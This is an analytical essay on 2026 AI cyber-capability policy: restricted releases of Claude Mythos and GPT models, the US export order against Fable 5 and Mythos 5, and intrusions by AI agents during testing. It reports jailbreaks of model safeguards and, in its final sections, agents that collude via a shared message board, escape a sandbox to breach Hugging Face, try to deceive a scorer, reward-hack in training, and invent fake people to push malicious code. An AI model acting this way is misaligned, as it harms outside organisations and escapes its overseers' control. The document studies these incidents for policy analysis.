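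Some critics also suspect a political motive. In October 2025, six months before the announcement, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, meaning rules that would favour established companies like itself. Project Glasswing gives this worry some support, because its first partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, which got a head start in repairing their products while smaller competitors had to wait.

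But Anthropic would want publicity whether its claims were true or false, so its motive is not evidence about what the model can do. Its commercial interest also cannot explain why AISI, a government body, saw the model take over a simulated network. The accusation is more relevant to who should decide on access. If a model is dangerous enough to ration, there is a case for someone other than its seller to choose who gets it, or at least to publish the criteria.

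### The same ability repairs software

The best argument for the application view is what the model's users did with it. By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's update. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. A ban on models that can find flaws would have blocked this work. Ball had this mix of danger and usefulness in mind when he called such models both weapons and products.

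There is some independent evidence of a wider effect. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that 21 major software organisations disclosed more than 3.5 times as many high- and critical-severity flaws in June as in any month before the Mythos announcement. Epoch AI cautions that part of the rise may come from more people looking for flaws. The count also measures how many flaws are being found, not how safe the software is.

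Repairs have come more slowly. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which is often written by volunteers. The security mailing list Openwall (2026) has a copy of the May figures for reports and patches.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
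| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The November figures include other Claude models, and 3,225 of the reports went to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Anthropic says it also does not notice some repairs. Even so, most of the reported flaws were apparently still open. In May the company could fairly reply that maintainers normally have 90 days, but by November that explained far fewer of the open flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

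Mozilla managed much better because it had paid staff, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. Companies that repair their own software can also move quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a commercial scanning tool, its customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Too few people are available to check and install repairs, and a better model for finding flaws does little to change that.

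An attacker who finds a single usable flaw can exploit it at once, while a defender must repair the software and persuade every user to install the new version. Even the repair can help the attacker, who may compare the old and new versions to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview can write exploits for flaws that are already known but not yet widely patched. They expect defenders to benefit more from such models in the long run, as happened with earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage for a while if developers release the models carelessly.

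This interval is a problem for the application view. Most countries already forbid breaking into computers, but a maintainer and a thief can send a model the same request to find a security flaw, so Anthropic decided in advance who could use Claude Mythos Preview.

### GPT-5.5 and the value of a delay

Anthropic's restrictions soon looked less decisive, because by mid-May 2026 OpenAI was selling a model with similar abilities, GPT-5.5, to the general public. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had each completed AISI's simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI sold its model with safeguards instead of withholding it.

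On the application view, the sale suggests that Anthropic was too cautious. It could also mean that OpenAI was not cautious enough. The scores don't show which is right, because they measure ability without safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from verifying the final version.

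On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models like Mythos Preview. The claim suited Anthropic's interests, since a competitor had just released such a model, but AISI's result supports it. Weak safeguards do not show that GPT-5.5 caused serious harm, because a model can be open to misuse without many people misusing it.

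The release of GPT-5.5 also lowered the marginal risk of releasing Mythos Preview, because an attacker refused by one company could try the other. The newer version of Mythos Preview still did better in AISI's tests, however. If each company reasons that the other's release lowers the risk of its own, both will eventually release their models. A developer that withholds a model on its own can gain some time for repairs but cannot decide how much.

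### From tested ability to rules of access

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on severe risks, sets thresholds for this decision. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it removes existing limits on the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from only a general goal.

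Tests on a simulated network without defenders cannot show that a model meets the parts of these definitions that concern well-defended targets. OpenAI therefore must use judgement and has sometimes assigned a level as a precaution. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model it treated as High. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists cyber tests by three outside groups, including AISI and its US counterpart, but the company still decides which level the results justify.

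A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys it, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI had to apply the development requirement in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

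OpenAI began releasing Astra two days later anyway, first to a limited set of organisations and then more widely. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. Astra was the most capable hacking model OpenAI had ever classified, but the company put it on general sale within days because it judged that it could withhold the model's most dangerous function from the public. The threshold reflects the capability view, but the resulting rule is about access and safeguards, as the system view would suggest.

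Anthropic had moved in the same direction. Six months after it announced a model for a few dozen chosen organisations, any qualifying security professional could apply to use its successor. Anthropic's October note on Project Glasswing describes three levels of access, which security professionals can apply for according to their work. Every level offers the company's most capable models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, with fewer filters on cyber requests. Existing Glasswing members move to a level called Specialized Access.

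Both companies wrote these rules themselves and can change them, although by June the US government had intervened with an export order against two newer Anthropic models. The rules also depend on the company checking applicants properly and on its filters working for everyone else. A developer's own staff and automated agents may use a model before any customer does, sometimes without those filters. Rules about customer access do not cover that stage, but OpenAI's requirement for safeguards during development is meant to.

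## The US export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later officials let a few approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they withdrew the order.

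Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in their safeguards and customers, so the episode is close to a natural experiment. The underlying model's abilities cannot explain why officials treated the two products differently or changed their minds about one of them.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one new model. Mythos 5 went to vetted partners in Project Glasswing without the usual blocks on hacking requests. Fable 5 went on general sale on 9 June with blocks on hacking requests and most biology and chemistry requests. Anthropic's launch post, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), also describes a planned version for selected biologists, with the biology blocks off and the hacking blocks on.

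Fable 5's safeguards against hacking work in two stages. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model. The system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. When it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to another model, so in those sessions the public was in effect using Mythos 5.

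The blocks greatly limit what a customer can do. In a test on an older version of Firefox, Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4%), compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. A customer who tried this through Fable 5 should succeed about as often as with Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 would handle the request. On ExploitBench, a similar test involving Google's Chrome browser, the safeguards flagged Fable 5 in 407 of 410 attempts.

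These results support the system view, but only as long as the blocks hold. AISI's testers needed a few hours to get answers to single questions about hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a complete one. Anthropic published these findings at launch and said its safeguards were extremely difficult, but not impossible, to break. Outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks most or all of the blocked abilities at once.

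### From voluntary review to compulsory licence

A week before the launch, President Trump had signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would then decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models could voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, which they could choose together with officials.

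The review plan follows the capability view, since a model would qualify for review based on its test score. Another part of the order fits the application view because it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

According to Tech Policy Press, some officials had earlier compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves new drugs. But the signed text stated that nothing in its section on frontier models authorised a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

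The 60 days ran until 1 August, so the review process did not yet have to exist when Anthropic released Fable 5. Anthropic says the US government had nevertheless helped test the safeguards in the preceding weeks. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that officials had also tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release.

In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) writes that the Commerce Department reportedly sent its letter because an Amazon researcher had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and Amazon's chief executive had passed it on to officials. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. It required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use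 either model.

Because Anthropic shut down both models completely, the order also affected Americans and allied governments. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that AISI lost access to models it was testing.

### Is answering a foreigner's prompt an export?

The Commerce Department controls exports of dual-use goods, software and technology under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the Export Administration Regulations. Under these regulations, it can privately notify a company by an "is informed" letter that the company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

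Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has fairly often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

Commerce cited two legal grounds. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is a provision of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows officials to require a licence if an item might end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

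Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds that the second ground does not fit the order. The rule concerns particular countries and uses, but the order covered nearly everyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. A Canadian programmer writing software for lawyers needed a licence, just as a Russian intelligence officer did. Commerce also did not explain what military-intelligence use it feared.

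Neither ground makes clear what the "export" was. Commerce could have been trying to control the weights, the model as a whole, its answers, or access to it, and the legal case differs for each.

The case for controlling weights is the clearest, because whoever has the weights has the technology. Sending them abroad is much like sending a blueprint. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) points out that customers never receive the weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign researchers, including some it needed to repair the safeguards.

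Treating the model itself as the controlled item was new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that "technology" in export control law means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. Commerce did not identify that item. The regulations list "models" as a form technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before anyone used the word for a program like Fable 5.

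Rozenshtein suggests that the model's answers might be a better target. Instructions for building a cyberweapon could be information needed to develop a controlled item, and the customer does receive them. This theory comes closest to the application view, because it would not restrict a lawyer's contract summary. But it does not fit Commerce's letter, which, as Harvard Law Review notes, named the two models and did not single out any kind of answer.

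The order's practical effect depended on controlling access, but the Commerce Department's own past positions weighed against treating access as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that using software over the internet is not an export if the customer receives neither technology nor source code. In a 2016 rule, it added that potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

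Commerce's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers looks more like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review objects that the same reasoning would apply to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule covers only the source code.

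The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, which makes the order against Fable 5 harder for Commerce to defend. If using the model over the internet does not count as receiving it, there was no export. If it does count, Anthropic could argue that the exemption applies because it had already released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It could not make that argument for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

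Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Later analyses are more sceptical, and they seem right about access. The department's authority is strongest over the weights, which no customer had, and weakest over the remote use it stopped.

### The 2025 rule on weights and the encryption cases

The US government had already written a narrower rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It added the weights of the most capable models to the list of controlled technology, with a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule, which it said "stifled American innovation", and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it.

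The 2025 rule was meant to stop foreign governments and companies from obtaining their own copies of a model's weights, so it would not have prevented a customer in Toronto from asking Fable 5 a question. The 2026 letter went much further by covering remote use, but it was secret, applied to one company and came without notice. The administration that sent it had rejected the 2025 rule as too burdensome, though that rule was published and developers could see in advance which models it covered.

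The dispute over encryption is an older precedent. In the early 1990s the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition, on the same list as missiles and ammunition. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide their messages, although banks and ordinary people needed it to protect theirs. The controls sometimes depended on form more than content. In 1994 officials allowed Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* to be exported but required a licence for a disk containing source code printed in the book.

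Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge held that source code is speech under the First Amendment. President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's dual-use rules in 1996, but Bernstein continued his case against those rules.

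In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one for Bernstein. It found that the licensing scheme unlawfully restrained publication, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had neither a firm deadline for a final decision nor a proper way to challenge a refusal in court. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but Commerce relaxed its rules in January 2000 before it could do so, and the appeal in *Bernstein* therefore set no binding precedent.

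The case helps Anthropic less than it may seem to. Bernstein wanted to publish code for other programmers to read, and the panel relied on the fact that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. Anthropic keeps its weights secret, and nobody could read them for ideas anyway. A developer that publishes its weights might have a somewhat better claim, though a court would still have to decide whether billions of numbers express anything. Customers could argue that they have a right to receive a model's answers, which are ordinary text.

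The panel's complaint about procedure applies better to this case. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no standard to meet and no specific account of the security concern, so the company could not know what would get the models back online.

Comparing AI models with encryption also overlooks a difference in what they do. Encryption mainly protects its user, and officials worried about what it would hide, whereas Mythos 5 can write code that exploits software vulnerabilities. The government therefore had a stronger reason to act in 2026 than in the 1990s, even if its legal authority was weaker.

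### Was the order justified?

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic objected that the jailbreak method it had seen was narrow and had turned up only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. It argued that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases. The R Street Institute similarly considers such weaknesses a routine part of software that developers should patch.

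Nationality was also a poor basis for the restriction. If the safeguards had failed, an American criminal could have exploited the failure as easily as a foreign criminal, but the letter's wording left Americans free to use both models. The order became a general safety measure only because Anthropic could not sort its customers by nationality.

Some critics suspected that a grudge was behind the order. The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. In August, a federal judge in a separate case found the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic illegal, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

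That ruling makes the suspicion reasonable, but it isn't direct evidence of Commerce's motives. Although only Anthropic received an order, the government also put pressure on OpenAI, asking it in June to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, makes the best case for the order, in an account Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks says that a credible partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it is unlikely to exaggerate a warning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that five other companies helped find the workaround, and that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

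If that report is accurate, the flaws found in the demonstration are a poor measure of the danger, because a tester can show that safeguards fail without doing anything harmful. Anthropic's comparison with GPT-5.5 also covers only what the demonstration found. With safeguards off, Mythos 5 reached 78% of the stages in ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 reached 34%, so a complete failure of Fable 5's safeguards would have given the public capabilities it could not get from GPT-5.5.

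The severity of the problem therefore depends on how much of the model's ability the method unlocked. As a rough illustration using the Firefox scores, if Fable 5 normally succeeds 8.8% of the time, like Opus 4.8, and each attempt to get past its blocks has a 5% chance of giving the user the unrestricted model, which succeeds 88.4% of the time, the overall success rate rises to 8.8 + 0.05 × (88.4 − 8.8), or about 12.8%. With a universal jailbreak, it rises to 88.4%. Anthropic believed the method was close to the first case, while officials believed it was closer to the second. The public evidence is too limited to tell who was right, since the most detailed accounts come from the two parties to the dispute.

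Another argument for the government is that the order worked quickly. Prosecutors can act only after a crime, and Congress had given no agency the power to suspend an unsafe model. Anthropic could also restore a hosted model within a day once officials were satisfied, so an unnecessary shutdown was harmful but reversible. Going eighteen days without Fable 5 is a small loss if the order averted a real chance of a wave of serious attacks, but a large one if the model would only have found a few minor flaws that GPT-5.5 could find too.

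Even so, officials could have asked outside experts to check the demonstration and told Anthropic what it had to fix. Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for such a power earlier that month, provided that it rested on independent assessment and included protection against political favouritism, both of which the order lacked.

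### What changed before the withdrawal

On 26 June Lutnick exempted a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. He wrote in a letter that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for these partners. Fortune (2026) notes that the letter did not mention Fable 5, which stayed offline. On 30 June Commerce lifted the requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

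The table shows what each decision depended on.

| Date in 2026 | Official decision | What it depended on | Closest view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Plan voluntary reviews of the most capable models | Score on a classified hacking test | Capability |
| 12 June | Require a licence for foreigners to use either model | The named models, users' nationality and a reported gap in Fable 5's safeguards | Capability in form, system in motive |
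| 26 June | Exempt listed organisations using Mythos 5 | Who the users were | System |
| 30 June | End the licence requirement for both models | New safeguards and promises by Anthropic | System |

The letter of 12 June is the hardest to classify. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards was a reason to suspend Fable 5, but Mythos 5 had no hacking blocks to bypass, and its partners already had everything a jailbreak could unlock. Including Mythos 5 makes sense if officials considered the weights themselves dangerous. Yet the order did not restrict American users of either model, and The Next Web reports that the NSA had kept using an earlier Mythos model while the administration opposed wider civilian access. The government evidently considered the same ability acceptable for some users.

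The relief of 26 June supports the same conclusion. Officials restored Mythos 5 first, although it refused far less than Fable 5, because they knew who would be using it. They had no reason to restore one product before the other if the danger lay in the model alone, and if it lay in what the software would do for anyone who asked, they might have started with Fable 5.

By 30 June Anthropic had added filters to Fable 5 that blocked more hacking tasks, according to The Edge Singapore. DW reports that the company had also promised to look for and deal with security risks. In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick called the result "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic announced no weaker version of the model, and Mythos 5 returned with the same hacking ability that had supposedly justified the order.

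This is good evidence of what officials were willing to accept, but not proof that the new filters made Fable 5 safe. Commerce had other reasons to settle. Rozenshtein pointed out that a long ban on one of the country's best models could have damaged confidence in the whole US industry, and Anthropic's customers had begun to sue. Since the filters, the promises and the pressure all came within 18 days, nobody outside the talks can tell how much each mattered.

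### Who chooses the customers

Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, brought the only known court challenge to the order. It sued on 23 June because its programmers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5, and argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reports that Legion dropped its claims in early July, after Commerce had withdrawn the order. No judge decided whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, so Commerce can claim again that it is.

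Meanwhile, officials gained influence over releases by less formal means. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces a CNBC report from July, in which two unnamed people said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. One of them said future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying that all cooperation was voluntary and that developers alone decided when and how widely to release a model.

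Both accounts could be true, because a developer that has watched the government shut down a competitor's product has a strong reason to volunteer. In June OpenAI described its restricted release as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

The July report also covers a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The June executive order told the clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. CNBC's source said it would also put the White House in charge of approving who could use new models, a power the order does not mention. If so, the government would take over the choice of who gets access, which Anthropic had made itself under Project Glasswing. That would answer the complaint that a seller should not choose who gets a dangerous product, but officials can favour some companies over others just as easily.

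Export restrictions like this one also become less useful as foreign models improve. In the same week in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which according to CNBC had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Sacks, who had defended the order a month earlier, warned that "this is how you lose the AI race". Alvin Graylin and Jon Rosenwasser conclude in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading and that the United States should regulate it at home instead. China may be moving towards its own controls. Business Standard reports that the Chinese commerce ministry has talked to the makers of the country's best models about banning their export.

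Mayer Brown proposed a more orderly approach, in which Commerce would publish the technical features that make a model a concern and apply the same control to every developer with such a model. Commerce had apparently not done so by August, when Americans for Responsible Innovation still considered the government's criteria unspecified. On 1 September Anthropic released the next version of the model, again as a Fable for the public, with extra safeguards, and a Mythos for approved users, with fewer.

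## Intrusions by AI agents during tests and training in 2026

Rules about who may buy a model cannot prevent harm done before the model has customers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during an internal test. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, and the UK's AISI found that agents it was testing had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

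These intrusions are hard cases for the application view because no customer asked for them and nobody at OpenAI, Anthropic or AISI appears to have intended them. Supporters of that view can reply that the testers were the users and set the models up badly.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each one gives an agent a program with a known flaw and tells it to retrieve a hidden code, called a flag, using only that flaw. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers. It relied on a sandbox without direct internet access to contain the agents.

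OpenAI says most of the activity came from a research model that it did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents involved ran on this model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, without its usual filters. The three investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices.

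From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The next day some began leaving messages for one another in a shared internal system, and about 1,200 eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. They ran their own commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories.

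Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents' motive is harder to establish. Many of the exercises were probably impossible, since ExploitGym's creators estimate that the specified flaw is useless for 30 to 40% of the target programs. Wijk and colleagues found that agents stuck on such exercises looked for ways to cheat. Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags directly, but they inferred from ExploitGym's published description that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained that way. OpenAI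 had not set up that check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags.

The agents spent days trying to deceive a check that did not exist. The investigators conclude that this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's report, the agents were looking for solutions to the exercises. The investigators' explanation makes more sense for agents that already had their flags, although both motives may have played a part. But the investigators had far too much text to read, so they left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the model deliberately misrepresented what happened.

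Seven hundred agents were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, but that low share is misleading because the agents influenced one another. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because it would help the group. Multiplying the number of runs by an average chance of misbehaviour can still give the right expected number of incidents, but it hides the possibility that hundreds of agents will misbehave at once.

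### The tests at Anthropic and AISI

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's 30 July disclosure that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests going back to April. A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

AISI's case began two days earlier, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

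In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the alert and has found no resulting harm, though it says harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance.

Unlike OpenAI, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not have to escape. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI does not know when the agent understood that its targets were real, or how far it treated them as part of the exercise.

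### METR's argument about the time before release

METR had warned about this stage of development in a January 2025 essay, *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Most developers' safety policies then focused on testing a model before its public release. METR argued that this makes sense for products such as cars, toys and medical devices, which mainly endanger their users, but that a company can put outsiders at risk even if it keeps a powerful model to itself.

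METR described three risks that a test just before release comes too late to prevent. Someone could steal the weights, an employee could misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, even during training. METR therefore wanted developers to test earlier, monitor internal use, secure the weights and tell the public how they manage the risks. It compared these duties to the precautions that governments require of laboratories working with dangerous pathogens, which apply long before anyone sells a product.

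The events of 2026 strongly support the third part of the warning. OpenAI's report traces the behaviour to training runs in May, when agents that could not reach files they needed began probing the system around them and leaving messages for other agents. The intrusions are not evidence about stolen weights or malicious employees. The agents also did not do the most alarming things METR had imagined, such as copying their own weights to outside computers or gathering human supporters. The agent in AISI's case came closest to gathering supporters, but it was seeking a maintainer's approval for some code.

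The intrusions also complicate METR's advice to test models earlier. All three organisations were already testing their models for dangerous abilities, and the testing put outsiders at risk. To learn how well a model can hack, a tester has to give it tools, time and a difficult target, and remove the filters that would make it refuse. If the model is more capable than expected, the tester may not learn of an intrusion until the victim reports it. Earlier testing helps only if the tests are well contained, so METR's recommendations on monitoring and security matter at least as much.

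### The case against the testers

A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal gives the opposing interpretation. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition and blames impossible tasks, training that rewarded cheating, almost unlimited computing budgets, a poorly secured sandbox and the decision to disable standard safeguards. Its writers claim no expertise in AI, but their account of the causes largely matches OpenAI's.

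OpenAI's report describes an agent that was rewarded for cheating during training. The agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software, but it found a way to copy the hidden original. Such behaviour became more common over the training runs that produced the research model.

No model has ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises (22%), yet these made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved (0.93 ÷ 198 compared with 0.07 ÷ 700). Agents were more likely to use the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

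OpenAI had several chances to intervene. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were already using an improvised message board, but the staff on duty said there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, other staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal system. OpenAI fixed the flaw the agents had used and restarted its hacking tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

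AISI is open to similar criticism. It had not told its agents what they must not do on the internet, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to conclude that no permitted solution existed. Willison was surprised that AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the incidents were a publicity stunt for the developers' products. That theory is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's embarrassing account of its own mistakes.

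These criticisms show that better practice could have prevented much of the damage, but some go too far. The testers asked agents to hack only particular targets. ExploitGym required agents to use one specified flaw in one program, and OpenAI notes that the agents at AISI had permission to attack only the simulated networks. The instruction to hack therefore doesn't fully explain why agents attacked other systems.

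Breakthrough Journal also says that every prominent incident arose in a setting designed to test the models' limits. The incidents in May arose during more ordinary tasks, with one agent trying to complete a spreadsheet and another needing a file about proteins. At AISI, some agents misbehaved even though they had the instructions needed to solve the task as intended. Impossible hacking exercises made the behaviour more likely but do not fully explain it.

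The essay compares such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to find where it fails. The comparison is good, but it supports regulation before sale. Aviation authorities restrict where prototypes can fly because a crash can kill bystanders on the ground.

### Different models and different set-ups

One way to judge whether the models or the set-up was the main problem is to ask whether weaker models did less harm in the same set-up, and whether the same models behaved much better in a sound one. There is some evidence on both questions, but none from a controlled experiment.

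AISI's runs allow a rough comparison between models. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 must account for the other nine runs with incidents, out of its 43 (21%). Sol had incidents in 1 of 35 runs (3%), and the other five models had none in 44. A model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would almost certainly have done so at least once in 44 runs. But a model that misbehaved in 5% of runs would have had about a one in ten chance of getting through 44 without an incident, so this result does not show that the other five models were safe.

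The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, and Sol used a login credential that another developer's agent had left in public. It is unclear how much of the difference came from ability and how much from training.

A later AISI experiment took place entirely in simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports the results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target depends on. Nobody had asked for one, and the victims were outside the scope of the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol completed such attacks in 6.3% of runs.

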